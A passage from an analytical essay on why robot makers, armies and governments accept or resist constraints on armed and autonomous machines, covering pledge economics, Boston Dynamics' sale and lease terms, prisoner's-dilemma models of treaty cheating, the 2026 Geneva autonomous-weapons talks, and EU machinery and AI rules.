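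Whether a company profits from refusing to arm its robots depends on its mix of civilian and military customers. Suppose it sells 1,000 robots a year to civilians at $75,000 each, and an army offers to buy 100 armed ones at the same price and profit. Accepting the $7.5 million order loses money if the bad publicity reduces civilian sales by more than 10%. Foundation, by contrast, has few civilian sales to protect. Leasing ten humanoids at its commercial rate of $100,000 would bring in $1 million a year, compared with $24 million in military contracts.

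This helps to explain who signed the pledges. Most of the six companies behind the 2022 letter were selling to factories, warehouses and laboratories. Clearpath had more at stake, and HuffPost's *Ethical Robot Companies* predicted that its promise would hurt business in the short term. The company survived, and the industrial group Rockwell Automation bought it in 2023, mainly for its factory vehicles. Developers accept constraints voluntarily, but usually when the constraints suit the market they are already in.

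There is less evidence that customers punish a company whose robots are seen carrying guns. Unitree was worth about $9 billion just before its shares began trading in August 2026, despite the military footage and the Pentagon's listing. Its buyers may care more about a $1,600 price than about how an army uses the same machine, or they may not blame the company for that use.

Recruitment is harder to measure because nobody counts the people who never apply. A dozen resignations are very few for a company of Google's size, but experienced AI researchers are scarce.

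### Enforcing a pledge after the sale

A maker that refuses to arm its robots still has to stop customers from doing it. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), in the version of December 2025, prohibits using the robot to harm or intimidate any person or animal, as a weapon, or to enable a weapon. A buyer who does so faces several consequences:

- The warranty becomes void, and the company can refuse repairs.
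- The software licence ends at once, and Boston Dynamics may disable some or all of the robot's functions.
- The buyer loses the contract's cap on damages and must generally cover claims from people the robot injures.

These terms would deter a power company, which wants its inspection robot to work for years. An army that expects to lose a robot within weeks gains little from a 12-month warranty, and if the robot is as cheap as the Go2, the army could simply replace a broken one.

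Disabling the robot is the strongest of these measures, but the company first has to find out about the weapon. A gun with its own remote trigger works without the robot's software, and the robot might not be able to tell a rifle on its back from a camera of the same weight. The company also has to be able to disable the robot remotely. Perry described one method in 2020, which was to let a licence lapse so that the robot eventually deactivated. A buyer with a long licence could keep the robot offline, and a capable army could replace its computer. In 2022 the six companies promised to explore technical features that would reduce the risk, but they did not commit to installing any.

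Leasing gives the maker more control, as it does for the manufacturer in Asimov's stories. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), the company still owns the robot. The customer may not sublet it without consent, and the company can take it back after a breach. The company may also inspect the robot, but it must give ten days' written notice, which is enough time for a customer to remove a weapon.

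A buyer owns the robot from delivery and can resell it. The second owner never agreed to Boston Dynamics' terms and may not care about the lost warranty. The software licence does not transfer, so the company could still object to the new owner using it and perhaps disable the robot, if it knew where the robot was and could connect to it. Otherwise, it could only pursue the first buyer, who may have sold the robot in good faith to someone who claimed to want it for pipe inspections.

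## Rules that bind every competitor

When a robot maker refuses to arm its machines, an army can buy from a rival. A law or treaty can bind the rival too, and buyers or sellers who would reject a constraint that bound only them may then accept it. Sawyer and Singer wrote mainly about what firms and armies choose for themselves, rather than about rules that bind all competitors.

### Two armies and one constraint

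Suppose two hostile armies, A and B, each choose between constrained drones, which attack only targets a person has approved, and unconstrained drones. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B constrained | B unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| **A constrained** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A unconstrained** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

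If B constrains its drones, A gets 3 by constraining its own and 4 by not doing so. If B doesn't, A gets 0 with the constraint and 1 without it. Each therefore does better without the constraint whatever the other does, so both end up with 1, although both would get 3 if something held them to the constraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

An army whose rivals aren't constrained will buy unconstrained drones even if it would prefer that nobody had them. Its purchases show that it doesn't want to be the only side constrained, a weaker claim than Singer's conclusion that armies don't want constraints.

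### When cheating is hard to detect

Competitors still have an incentive to cheat after signing an agreement. Suppose A secretly drops the constraint, and B has a probability *q* of finding out in time to drop its own. A gets 1 if B finds out in time and 4 otherwise, which averages 4 − 3*q*. A would get 3 by complying, so it gains from cheating if *q* is less than 1/3.

A also has to consider that B may already be cheating. If A keeps the constraint and B doesn't, A gets 1 when it detects the cheating and 0 when it doesn't. If both armies are equally good at detection, A does better by keeping the constraint only if the probability that B is keeping it exceeds (1 − *q*) / 2*q*.

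| Chance of detecting a cheat | How likely B's compliance must be |
|---|---|
| 40% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 12.5% |

Better inspection therefore makes up for a lack of trust, but drones are hard to inspect. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but not a drone's software, which an army could replace the night before an attack. Inspectors could ask for records of past attacks, such as those Arkin wanted his robots to keep, but few armies would show a rival how they fight.

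### Constraints that help their user

Some constraints also benefit the army that adopts them, for example by keeping its drones from attacking its own troops. If that benefit is worth 2 points, the table becomes:

| | B constrained | B unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| **A constrained** | 5, 5 | 2, 4 |
| **A unconstrained** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each army now does better with the constraint whatever the other does, so neither needs a treaty. Any benefit above 1 point has this effect. A half-point benefit would not be enough by itself, but it would lower the detection rate needed to deter cheating from one in three to one in six.

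A treaty matters most for constraints that mainly protect the other side's civilians, because the army that adopts them gets little back.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the convention as a 1980 agreement with separate protocols for weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers.

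In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons and affirms the need for meaningful human control. The text only lists elements for a possible agreement, with no decision on whether it would be binding, although World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* called it the first global accord on the subject. Campaigners complained that the text did not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people.

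The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide the next steps. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The conference kept the two-year period but dropped the commitment to a protocol. The experts will develop "an instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, A News reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible.

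The United States opposes a binding treaty. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, quotes its working paper of 4 November, which proposed five more years of work on non-binding rules. The paper argues that:

- the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons;
- countries could adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes;
- a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it;
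- autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians compared with weapons that lack them.

The second argument is a good one, since a treaty written in 2016 would hardly have anticipated the drones now flying in Ukraine. But guidelines don't change the payoffs in the first table, because an army can ignore them without breaking a promise. Guidelines are more likely to work for constraints that benefit whoever adopts them. The fourth argument may be true of a missile that can steer away from a crowd, but a treaty could allow such missiles and still ban drones that choose which people to kill.

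Russia had not publicly stated its position before the talks but had previously resisted binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*. On the first day, it blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end, a demand no other state supported, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a *Guardian* article, accused Russia of deliberately obstructing the talks but said the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept.

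The number of states that want a treaty depends on how support is measured. About 100 supported binding rules at the conference, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 supporters worldwide, more than the convention's total membership. In October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that the Red Cross describes as a call to negotiate an instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama were among the states pressing hardest. Before the conference began, they proposed opening negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

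Britain, France and Germany proposed a compromise: states would negotiate an instrument first and decide later whether to make it binding. Some press reports have described France and Germany as supporting a binding instrument and others as opposing one, perhaps because their proposal could lead to either result.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty but not a ban on all autonomous weapons. In *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks* (2024), it asked states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those used against people, and to restrict the rest. This proposal could still allow a system that shoots down incoming missiles, but it would prohibit a drone that searches a trench for soldiers, even if the drone never mistook a civilian for a fighter. The Red Cross said after the conference that states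 had missed an opportunity.

### The effect of the consensus rule

The convention's parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement that the other 127 support. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the week:

1. A clear majority supported a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
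2. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law.
3. Overnight this became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about 2 a.m. the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

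Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the conference's president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, gave a similar account of the last step. He said that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Switzerland welcomed the result as a significant step forward.

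The experts must also work by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text again in 2028. The states that want one could leave the convention's process and write a separate treaty, as states did for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. At the 2006 review conference, Austria's delegate regretted that the parties had not agreed to negotiate on these weapons, according to the United Nations record. Two years later, a group of states banned them in their own treaty.

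Majority voting would remove the veto, but it could not make Russia join. A treaty without Russia and the United States would mostly constrain armies that were already willing to restrain themselves, and would put them at a disadvantage against armies outside it. The treaty might still discourage companies in member states from making the weapons, and governments outside it might have to weigh some embarrassment against the weapons' military value.

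Two rivals could also make their own agreement. According to Antena 3, the American delegation told the conference that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week. An agreement between the United States and China would need only two signatures, but each side would still need a way to detect cheating by the other.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

The same convention produced an earlier ban in October 1995, when its parties agreed by consensus on a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Such weapons were close to use. The US Army had developed a rifle-mounted laser, which the Pentagon cancelled that year, and a Chinese state company was offering a portable one for sale.

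The protocol has no inspections, yet armies have not made blinding lasers a normal weapon. This may be because an army that can already shoot an enemy soldier gains little from being able to blind him. In the first table, that would reduce the payoff from cheating from 4 to perhaps 3.1. With the other payoffs unchanged, a detection rate of about 5% would be enough to deter cheating. Armies also gave up little under the ban, because they could keep lasers for measuring distances and disabling sensors, even if those uses occasionally blinded someone.

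Autonomous drones are much more useful, especially against jamming, so an army would gain far more by breaking a ban on them. It may be getting too late to ban them before anyone depends on them, although fully autonomous attacks still seem rare.

Anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close, were in wide use when the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibited them. Canada and other supporters negotiated the treaty outside the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons because they could not get a complete ban there by consensus. More than 160 countries eventually joined and destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

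The treaty held up less well near Russia. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Finland had joined only in 2012 and had since destroyed about a million mines. All five had accepted the constraint while Russia had not, which puts them in the cell of the first table where A gets 0 and B gets 4. They apparently thought this disadvantage was unlikely to matter until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made an attack on them easier to imagine.

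The treaty allows a country to leave six months after giving notice, but if it is at war by then, its obligations continue until the war ends. Ukraine was already at war, so it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text contains no provision for suspension. A government that fears invasion therefore has a reason to leave before it needs the weapon.

The mine treaty still has value despite the withdrawals. Around 160 countries remain in it, and the five that left had destroyed their stockpiles, so they would have to make or buy new mines before using any. A country that left a treaty on autonomous weapons might need only a software update to start using them, and a long notice period would not help much if that update was ready.

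### Safety rules for products

Commercial rivals face a similar problem, but governments can solve it more easily because a national law binds every seller. Suppose a safeguard raises the price of a robot by 3%. A maker that adds it alone might lose 15% of its sales, because customers can switch to a rival. If the law requires every maker to add it, customers can only pay the higher price or go without a robot, and each maker might lose 3%. The market access rule works the same way for American brokers.

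The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023) will apply this principle to robots. It is due to replace the current machinery directive on 20 January 2027. The date first printed in the regulation was 14 January, and an official correction added six days. Among other things, the regulation requires that:

- a machine whose behaviour changes through learning must stay within its defined task and space;
- the maker must deal with the physical danger and psychological stress of working beside the machine;
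- an independent body must check certain safety components that use machine learning;
- the machine must record changes to safety-critical software.

The last requirement addresses owners who remove a constraint after buying the machine. An owner who substantially modifies a machine in a way that creates a new hazard or increases a risk can also take on the manufacturer's legal duties. A factory manager who wanted to exceed the contact limits for cobots would have to weigh that possibility against the extra output.

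The regulation also applies to imported machines, so a European robot maker can't lose sales in the EU to a foreign one that ignores it. A European factory that buys the robot has less protection, because a competitor in a country without such rules can run a faster robot and export its products to Europe.

The EU's AI Act (2024) bans a few uses outright, including AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause them significant harm. It also sets conditions for "high-risk" systems, such as human oversight and risk management, but most of these duties have not yet taken effect. Both laws are conditional constraints, and neither has anything like Asimov's inaction clause.

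### How carmakers came to sell airbags

The car industry, which Sawyer used as an example of resistance to safeguards, has a longer record. General Motors offered airbags as an option from 1974 to 1976 but sold only about 10,000 cars with them, far fewer than it had planned. For much of the 1970s and 1980s, carmakers opposed rules that would have required automatic protection. In 1983 the US Supreme Court wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag".

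In 1991, Congress passed a law requiring airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year and in light trucks a year later. Annual sales of new cars and light trucks rose from about 12 million in 1991 to more than 17 million in 2000. The mandate evidently did not drive buyers away, but the economy was growing strongly, so the increase doesn't show that airbags attracted them. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017.

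A rule that binds every seller can still fail if drivers hate it. For the 1974 model year, the government required most new cars to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats fastened their belts. Even a bag of groceries on a seat could sometimes trigger it. Many owners disconnected the interlock, and Congress abolished the requirement before the end of 1974. Buying a different new car would not have helped these owners, so they were objecting to the constraint itself rather than to a disadvantage against other drivers. Participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys objected similarly to a law that would require every car to be programmed to sacrifice its passengers in some crashes.

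The airbag and the interlock both protected the people in the car, but only the interlock interrupted ordinary trips. The EU seems to have taken this into account in its rule on speed assistance, which has applied to all new cars since July 2024. When a driver exceeds the limit, the system gives a warning or eases off the accelerator. The driver can override it or switch it off for that trip, which makes the rule easier to accept but less effective.

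### Separate rules for civilian and military robots

EU laws leave out most military machines. The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons and machinery specially designed for military or police purposes, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The ISO standard for industrial robots and the Massachusetts bill on armed robots also have military exceptions. Governments are creating one set of constraints for civilian robots and leaving military ones to the laws of war and each army's own rules.

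A company that sells robots to both civilian and military buyers can build one robot that meets the civilian rules or develop a second version for the military. Suppose the second version costs $2 million to develop. That adds $20,000 to the cost of each robot if the company sells 100 of them to the military, but $200 if it sells 10,000. A small army would probably buy the civilian robot and either accept its limits or try to remove them. The Pentagon can get its own version, as it did with Claude Gov.

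The AI Act applies to any system that its maker markets for both military and civilian purposes, but it does not restrict an army's use of that system for military work. The Act can therefore require the maker of a robot dog to include a safeguard that an army could then switch off.

The EU's Machinery Regulation and AI Act treat police robots differently. The Machinery Regulation excludes robots specially designed for police, but the AI Act generally covers their AI unless it is used exclusively for defence or national security. If a police force buys the same robot dog as a factory, both laws can apply, because the dog was not specially designed for police. A maker could therefore avoid the machinery rules by designing a separate police model.
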